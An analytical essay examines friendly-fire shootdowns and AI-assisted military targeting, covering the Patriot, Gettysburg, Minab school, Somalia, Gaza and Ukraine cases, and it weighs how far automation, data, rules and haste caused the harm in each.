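The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as another contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to relay messages by radio through a neighbouring battery. With a fuller picture of the aircraft around them, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a Tornado with a broken transponder.

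About ten days later, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice, examined both losses and a third incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

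The board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", that air defence systems did not share enough information, and that Patriot's operating methods were poorly suited to this war. Patriot's protocol was "largely automatic", which the board accepted would be necessary under a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

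When friendly aircraft outnumber missiles by 4,000 to 1, even strong evidence can mislead. Suppose that a missile-like path is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, and that IFF silence is 20 times as likely. If these signs are independent, together they multiply the odds of a missile by 2,000, which still leaves only a one in three chance that the object is a missile. It is more probably an aircraft with people aboard, although a low threshold for firing may be rational when a missile could kill the air defence crew.

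The IFF problem was already known. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that acknowledged too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises and tests. The board was puzzled that such a familiar fault had never received enough support for a lasting fix.

The briefing and the board both recommended giving people more control, the briefing through manual operation and the board through changes to the software, displays and training. The Tornado case suggests that the board's changes matter more, because switching a battery to manual lets its crew veto a shot but gives them no new information for that decision. A person did decide to fire at the Tornado, but had only the computer's symbol and an unanswered IFF query to go on.

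### USS Gettysburg and the Kuwait losses

Two recent cases have raised similar questions about automation, though much less evidence is available about them. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles over the Red Sea at American jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman from an attack on Houthi targets in Yemen. One missile destroyed an F/A-18F that had been mistaken for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Times (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that a second jet narrowly escaped and that nobody suffered major injuries.

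The Navy released a 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's summary, reprinted by SeaWaves, stresses a lack of opportunities for integrated training. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also attributes the shootdown to many factors, some of them systemic.

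These published findings do not establish that automation caused the shooting, even though the Gettysburg carries the Aegis combat system. The equipment that failed could have been a computer that misclassified the jet, but it could equally have been a radio or data link that left the crew without information.

Like the Tornado, this aircraft was descending towards home when the defenders took it for a missile. Any aircraft returning to a defended base must fly towards the base's weapons, so course and descent are poor ways to tell it from an attacker. The Defense Science Board had recommended safe return corridors for this reason, though a corridor works only if the crew knows about it and the pilot can stay inside it.

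The other case happened on the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, the third day of the American war against Iran. Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the American command for the region, says that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

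Later reports suggest that a Kuwaiti fighter, rather than a ground-based missile battery, shot down the three US F-15s. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who say that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. Swarajya's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Mistakenly Shot Down Three US F-15 Jets* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single pilot fired three missiles. These accounts are preliminary, and CENTCOM declined to comment on them because of its investigation.

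Within days, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the losses to the debate over automated weapons, though no role for automation has been established. If the reports about the pilot are right, a person chose to fire three times, which would make this a poor example of a machine acting without human input. The pilot might still have acted on a wrong label from a radar or data link, but that is speculation.

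### Comparing the causes

| Case | Mistaken for | Main failures in the public record | Role of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Attacking F-14 | Wrongly matched IFF reply, false reports of descent, "assumed enemy" label | Measured height correctly; people labelled the aircraft and fired |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | No IFF reply, broad criteria, poor communications, training to trust the system | Computer misclassified the aircraft; the crew fired |
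| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Weak IFF and poor sharing of information across the force | System misclassified the aircraft under a largely automatic protocol |
| US Navy F/A-18F, 2024 | Incoming missile | Rushed training, failed equipment, crew missteps | None established |
| Three US F-15Es, 2026 | Not established | Not established; a Kuwaiti pilot reportedly fired | None established |

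Automation clearly contributed to two of the five cases, both involving Patriot. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted the system because of their official training, so the case fits the procedural error that Kahn and colleagues describe better than it fits individual automation bias.

### What about the shots that were right?

Patriot also had successes in the same war. According to the Defense Science Board, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the nine missiles hurt anyone in the coalition or did any damage.

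Failing to intercept a missile can do severe harm. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 people. The Register (2004) reprints the official finding that the Patriot battery there failed to track and intercept the missile because of a software problem. By comparison, Patriot's two shootings of friendly aircraft in 2003 killed three people.

That comparison is a good argument for having Patriot, but not for the settings it used in 2003. The rule that misclassified the Tornado was for anti-radiation missiles, so narrowing it would probably not have prevented any of the nine interceptions. Changing the rules for ballistic missiles to protect aircraft like White's would have needed more care.

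Correcting one kind of error can also encourage the other. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked USS Stark in the Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship did not fire back. American commanders then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to be shot at before firing. Fourteen months later, the Stark was one of the 16 reasons for the Vincennes captain's decision to fire. Investigators naturally advise firing sooner after a missed threat and waiting after a wrongful attack, so a force that learns only from its latest disaster may alternate between the two errors.

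### Can accident reports give an error rate?

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's friendly-fire rate in the 2003 war at 18% of engagements. That matches two engagements of friendly aircraft out of 11, with the other nine against ballistic missiles. The same two losses can give a very different rate when divided by something other than that total.

| Two friendly aircraft shot down, out of | Rate |
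|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18% |
| 41,000 coalition sorties | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot units | 1 in a million or less |

The first rate is the most useful to a commander judging how far to trust a decision to fire. The second gives a pilot the average risk of a flight. A supporter of automation could accurately quote the third, and a critic the first. All three are uncertain because they depend on only two events. If the engagements were independent, a true rate from about 2% to 52% of engagements would be compatible with two in 11.

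Even this simple calculation can't be done for the other cases without knowing how many tracks the crews examined and how many they correctly left alone. Crews' correct decisions are seldom reported publicly. The day before the Vincennes fired, USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 that might have been a threat. That encounter would probably be forgotten if the Vincennes had not shot down the airliner the next day, killing its passengers. Similarly, the second jet's narrow escape from the Gettysburg became public through an investigation that covered the loss of the first.

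Investigators also look for causes among crews that had accidents, which can make an ordinary problem look dangerous. Suppose that eight of ten crews that shot down a friendly aircraft had rushed their training. If 80% of all other crews had also rushed theirs, rushing made no difference to the risk. If only 20% had, crews that rushed their training had about 16 times the risk of crews that did not. A report on the ten accidents alone would read the same in both cases.

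These reports can establish how an accident happened if the evidence doesn't depend on memory. Several of the Vincennes' crew recalled that the airliner was at around 7,800 feet when the ship fired, and the ship's own report that day gave the same height. The tapes show that it was above 12,000 feet. It passed through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Without the tapes, investigators would have had several witnesses agreeing that the aircraft was descending.

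## What does the wartime record of AI-assisted targeting show?

The Vincennes investigators could check the crew's memories against the ship's data tapes, but nobody has published records of that quality for an attack planned with AI. The public evidence consists mainly of leaks from an unpublished Pentagon investigation, counts of civilian deaths, anonymous testimony and figures from people who work with the technology. It supports firm conclusions about a few attacks but rarely shows how much of the harm came from the software rather than from old data, permissive rules or haste.

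### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The most detailed account is Bloomberg's, carried in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation and puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* cites a UN report that used the Minab prosecutor's figures of 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a total of at least 175.

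The conditions for the mistake had existed for almost a decade. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. According to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays the New York Times, builders added a dividing barrier and a separate entrance in 2016. Commercial satellite images suggest that they had finished the work by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

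In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. That database kept listing the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

In late February 2026, planners sought attacks that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's naval division was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, officials told Bloomberg in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The order for such a large opening assault had left less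 time to finalise targets.

This was still deliberate targeting, because the building could not move and the United States had chosen when to start. A planner who looked at a recent image and wondered about the football pitch would have needed only minutes to check the site, without a new intelligence operation. A rule on the age of images would not have been enough, because someone would still have to compare a recent image filed under "Revolutionary Guard" with that label.

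Nobody from a civilian harm team looked at the site before the strike. The Pentagon had built up such teams after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who may be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, and people with direct knowledge said he cut staff across several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, shrank from ten people to one.

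Officials blamed the missing review partly on these cuts and partly on a decision to leave the team out of planning. The review had become routine but was not mandatory. At ten minutes per target, ten people could have reviewed 1,000 targets in about two working days, while one person would have needed about 21. Ten minutes might be enough to notice a playground, though not to map a neighbourhood. The Los Angeles Times acknowledges that it is unclear whether the team would have raised the alarm.

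### Human error or AI error?

Early accounts in March blamed people rather than AI. ARY News reported that Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. By September, officials involved in the investigation described a longer chain of failures that included too much reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why.

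The two accounts are largely compatible. Some people left the database entry uncorrected, and others assumed that software would catch the error. That assumption is a form of automation bias, which can cause a wrongful attack even when the AI works as its designers intended. Nobody has publicly shown that Maven malfunctioned.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users often form ideas about such tools that differ from what the contract says.

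Palantir's reply addresses liability but doesn't explain why staff were mistaken about what the software checked, which is a matter of training and design as well as contracts. A platform that combines more than 150 data feeds into one picture can easily give the impression that the feeds have already been reconciled. The published accounts don't describe the screen. Staff overlooked a warning if it showed when someone had last confirmed the building's use, but the design contributed to the error if it showed only a label.

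The evidence is stronger for some causes than for others.

| Possible cause | What officials have described | What would show how much it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The database listed a military site years after it became a school | The target file, to confirm that no other source supported the listing |
| Software | Staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Maven's logs, showing how it ranked the site and what warnings it displayed |
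| Rules and staffing | No civilian harm team reviewed the site | A trial in which such a team reviews the same file among many others |
| Pace | The opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets | Error rates for targets that staff reviewed before and after the deadline tightened |

The faulty data is already a fairly clear cause, because a correct entry would very probably have kept the school off the list. Haste explains less. The entry was wrong for roughly nine years, most of which had nothing to do with the February deadline, so haste can't explain how the error got there, though it can explain why the last people able to catch it did not. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to check the entry against a different source.

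The Minab strike does not establish an error rate for the opening day either. One known misidentification among 1,000 targets is a rate of 0.1%, but this is a minimum, since a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse would attract little attention. 72news (2026), a Russian regional news site, cites The Atlantic as reporting that American forces hit 13,000 targets over the first weeks of the war. An error rate of 0.1% would mean 13 wrongful attacks, and a rate of 1% would mean 130.

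### The checks that came afterwards

After the strike, Palantir built new functions into Maven. According to the Bloomberg account in the Los Angeles Times, a person familiar with the work said these functions recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

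That is encouraging, and it shows that such automatic checks were technically possible soon after the strike. But "some anomalies" could mean three wrong buildings or 300 misspelt place names. The statement also omits how many errors the checks missed and how many sound targets they wrongly flagged.

The Pentagon could test the functions by loading the data as they stood on 27 February and running the functions on the whole target list. If they flagged the school and 20 other sites, one analyst could review all 21 in three and a half hours, at ten minutes each. If they flagged 600, hurried staff might start dismissing the warnings. Passing this test would be only weak evidence that the functions work, because the designers already knew about Minab. The designers would also need to show that the functions find errors nobody had told the designers about.

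The result would depend heavily on which records the software checks. If it read only the main database, it would repeat that database's mistakes. The 2019 remarks could have helped only if the software could access the separate system and match a comment about new walls to the right coordinates. It is unclear from published descriptions whether the software can now do this.

### Has the Pentagon published its report?

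The Pentagon does not appear to have published its findings on the Iran school strike by late November 2026. Some of its personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and its full investigation began in March. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, also describes a delay to a related intelligence review.

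Members of Congress have tried to make the Pentagon release its report. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted it (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). On 22 November, after the elections, 72news wrote that the causes of the strike had still not been stated.

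By September, the US government had not publicly admitted responsibility for the Minab school strike. ARY News wrote in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but that report confused a preliminary internal finding with a public admission. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Weapons analysts had identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

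The main independent finding comes from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which in September reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission examined the Minab school strike and a second attack the same day, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd and killed 22 people. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

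A White House spokeswoman, quoted by Zee News, dismissed the UN Human Rights Council and said Iran was the only party that had committed war crimes. She did not offer another explanation for the missing verification. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court's. Still, its conclusion about verification does not depend on what role AI played. Images that anyone could buy showed the school, so checking was feasible with or without Maven.

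### From 1,000 targets a day to 5,000

Maven's capacity has reportedly risen from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. This figure measures how many targets staff can process through the system, not how many forces attack or how many are correctly labeled. It could be the same whether staff approved all 5,000 proposed targets or rejected 4,000 of them as poor.

Processing more targets requires many more analysts to check them. If each review takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets a day require 21 analysts and 5,000 require 104. With only 21 analysts, the time for each of the 5,000 falls to two minutes. Commanders can avoid this by using less than the full capacity, and the war in Iran suggests that they rarely need all of it. Even if the "first weeks" in which American forces hit 13,000 targets were only two weeks, the average was about 930 a day. A force that can process 5,000 targets a day but attacks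 930 has time to review each one repeatedly, provided it has the analysts to do so.

The public figures don't show how the Pentagon uses the spare capacity. An investigator would need to know how many targets staff proposed, reviewed, rejected and attacked each day, and how many hours they spent on review. More rejections as the capacity grew would be a good sign, and more attacks without more hours of review would be a bad one.

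### Somalia before and after Maven

A single disaster can't show whether AI makes wrongful attacks more or less common. A better test would compare many strikes with and without AI. The closest attempt so far is *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published in November 2026 by the monitoring group Airwars and the American news outlet The Intercept. It reports that, on the available evidence, introducing Project Maven's software did not reduce harm or make targeting more accurate.

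*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the Intercept article, relies on the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting that the software arrived at Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had been recording alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so it could compare the number of strikes and reported civilian deaths in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The results below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, and the deaths per strike follow from its figures.

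| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

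The second part is less certain than it looks. The reported shares would match civilian harm in nine of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones. Even if the risk per strike had not changed, a gap that large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. Reliably detecting a rise in risk from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 would take about 680 strikes in each period.

The number of strikes did rise, and finding more targets was one of Maven's purposes, but American policy also changed in the same year. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted the "near certainty" standard for avoiding harm to non-combatants there. The White House would not explicitly confirm or deny the change.

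Commanders could also attack a wider group of people. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that the older rules required a person to pose a threat to the United States, while the new ones required only that officials judge them a member of the armed group al-Shabab. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) adds that the Pentagon moved the authority to approve strikes from the White House to lower levels of command. Each of these changes would probably produce more strikes even without any software.

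The timing supports this explanation. In a January 2018 report, archived as Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than three times the previous year's total. Maven didn't reach Somalia until that first year was nearly over. The count combines two countries, so it can't replace monthly figures for Somalia, but the pace of strikes had evidently risen by the time the software arrived.

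The new rules came nine months before Maven, so the two years before Maven mix 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. Airwars could divide the strikes into three groups: those under the old rules, those under the new rules without Maven, and those under the new rules with it. Comparing the last two groups would come closer to isolating Maven's effect, although the middle group would cover few strikes and other things also changed, including greater use of private contractors. But if the higher toll per strike had already appeared by the summer of 2017, Maven could not have caused it.

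The number of civilian deaths is also disputed. In 2019, US Africa Command claimed that more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. On the same day, Amnesty International alleged that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, archived in 2025, listed five civilian deaths that the military had confirmed since 2007, while Airwars itself estimated 91 to 167.

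That lower estimate of 91 covers the whole campaign, yet the minimum counts in the new analysis total 104 for only four years. The older estimate excludes incidents whose reporting Airwars graded below fair. The new analysis may have included them, or Airwars may have revised its records. If weaker reports were more common after 2017, when journalists and campaigners paid more attention, part of the apparent rise would come from fuller reporting. An analyst could check this by repeating the comparison with only the best-documented incidents.

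The Intercept recognises most of these difficulties. It says the military rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the technology's role in a large enough sample. Its headline is literally true, since civilian deaths did rise when the military introduced the software, but the figures don't establish that the software caused the rise. They also don't support the claim that AI made the strikes safer. In response to questions from Airwars and The Intercept, Palantir said that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny quotes no figures from the company for Somalia.

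Any effect in Somalia came from an early version of Maven, which recognised objects in drone video. Palantir took over from Google only after 2018, so Somalia provides little evidence about the platform that planners used for Minab. Attributing harm to the software would require a record of which strikes used it and what it marked in each. Oladipo writes that Africa Command has recently stopped giving reporters casualty estimates, which will make future comparisons harder.

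### The vehicle at Barisha

Maven's role in one early strike is known. One night in October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a labourer named Barakat home from work at an olive press. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed. The commander on the ground then called in an attack, which killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

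Barakat says the three of them were civilians. The American military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

If Barakat is right, this attack was wrongful even though the recognition software correctly identified a vehicle. The error was in judging the people inside to be a threat, which a label such as "vehicle" does not address. But the software still mattered, because the observers had not seen the car and might never have attacked it otherwise. Investigators who looked only for a faulty component would clear the program, but they might place it near the start of the chain of events if they asked what would have happened without it.

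If the vehicle had been carrying fighters to defend the compound, the software's detection might have saved the soldiers inside. Judging the decision at Barisha would require the video, the messages between the observers and the commander, and the commander's evidence of hostile intent. A better detector finds more civilians as well as more fighters, so people have more quick decisions to get right.

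### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The debate over Gaza is about two Israeli systems, the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups. Most public claims about them come from anonymous Israeli sources who spoke to +972 and Local Call. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. They also said officers had approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred and finding the system about 90% accurate.

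The sources also said the army would accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter, and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

Israel's military denies much of this. It says that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also says that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers assess the expected civilian harm for each attack. The dispute is partly about what to call the system, since a database that combines several sources and returns a list of suspected fighters creates much the same problem for a reviewer. There is also a factual dispute about how carefully analysts checked the list.

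The claim about 20-second reviews is the best known but among the least well supported. It is based on one officer's account of what he usually did, and later reporting disputes that reviews were so short. Even if his account is honest, it may not reflect the average across many units and months. The system's time stamps would resolve the question if they recorded when an analyst opened each file and when someone approved it.

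Careful review of the whole list would have been a large but feasible job. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Checking them for ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 analysts could complete in 39 eight-hour days. An army that wanted to attack most of those people within weeks would have had to use more analysts or accept less checking.

If "90% accurate" means that nine in ten of the people Lavender marked belonged to an armed group, about 3,700 of the 37,000 did not. If it means something else, such as the share of known members the system found, the number of people wrongly marked could be much higher or lower. The sample was also checked for links to an armed group, which do not necessarily make someone a lawful target.

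For harm to bystanders, the casualty limits may well have mattered more than the accuracy. Suppose a strike on a junior fighter's home is expected to kill 15 civilians besides the man himself. If he is correctly identified, 15 civilians die. If he is not, 16 do. At 90% accuracy, the expected number is

0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 16 = 15.1

A perfect version of Lavender would lower this to 15. Most strikes presumably caused far fewer deaths than the limit allowed, and an attack on a misidentified target also achieves nothing. But where the rules permitted that many deaths, even a perfect classifier would have prevented very few of them in each strike. The software could still have increased total deaths by giving officers more names to apply the limit to.

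To separate these effects, an investigator would need records of where each target came from, how long its review took, which casualty limit applied and who died. The investigator could then compare targets that Lavender proposed with ones that analysts found by other means under the same limit. Neither the anonymous accounts nor the official denials include this information. It is plausible that automation raised the number of attacks in Gaza, but nobody has measured how much of the harm it caused.

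### Hitting targets and choosing them in Ukraine

The most favourable figures from any current war come from Ukraine, and they concern the narrower task of steering a drone to its target. Small attack drones often lose their radio link near the end of a flight because jamming, hills or trees disrupt the signal. With terminal guidance, the operator selects a vehicle on the screen, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it until impact.

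Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this kind of autonomy had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The gain makes sense because the software removes a common cause of failure rather than interpreting the scene. However, the figures are broad estimates, not results from a controlled trial. The drones with this autonomy may have had better pilots or easier targets, and units would need to assign guidance at random among similar missions to rule this out.

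The figures measure how often a drone hits what the operator chose, not whether the operator chose correctly. Suppose operators send 100 drones and mistake something harmless for a target in 2% of cases. If 15% of the drones hit, they will make 0.3 mistaken hits on average; if 75% hit, they will make 1.5. Mistaken hits are 2% of all hits in both cases, but each mistaken choice is five times as likely to destroy something in the second. Better guidance also means that fewer drones veer off and hit something nearby, so overall it could either increase or reduce harm to civilians.

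Automatic target selection is harder, and the public results are much weaker. The drone maker Ihor Matviyuk estimates that it catches fewer than half of targets, but his estimate does not cover wrongly selected objects. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise a 75% hit rate for a drone whose software could not tell a military lorry from a civilian one.

Most civilians have left the area near the front, so a high share of the possible targets there are military, which also makes any selection software look more accurate. In Ukraine, drone units record video of many of their attacks, a kind of evidence that is missing for Somalia and Gaza. Reviewers could watch a random sample of that footage, including attacks that missed, and count how often the target was not military, without knowing whether a person or a program had selected it.
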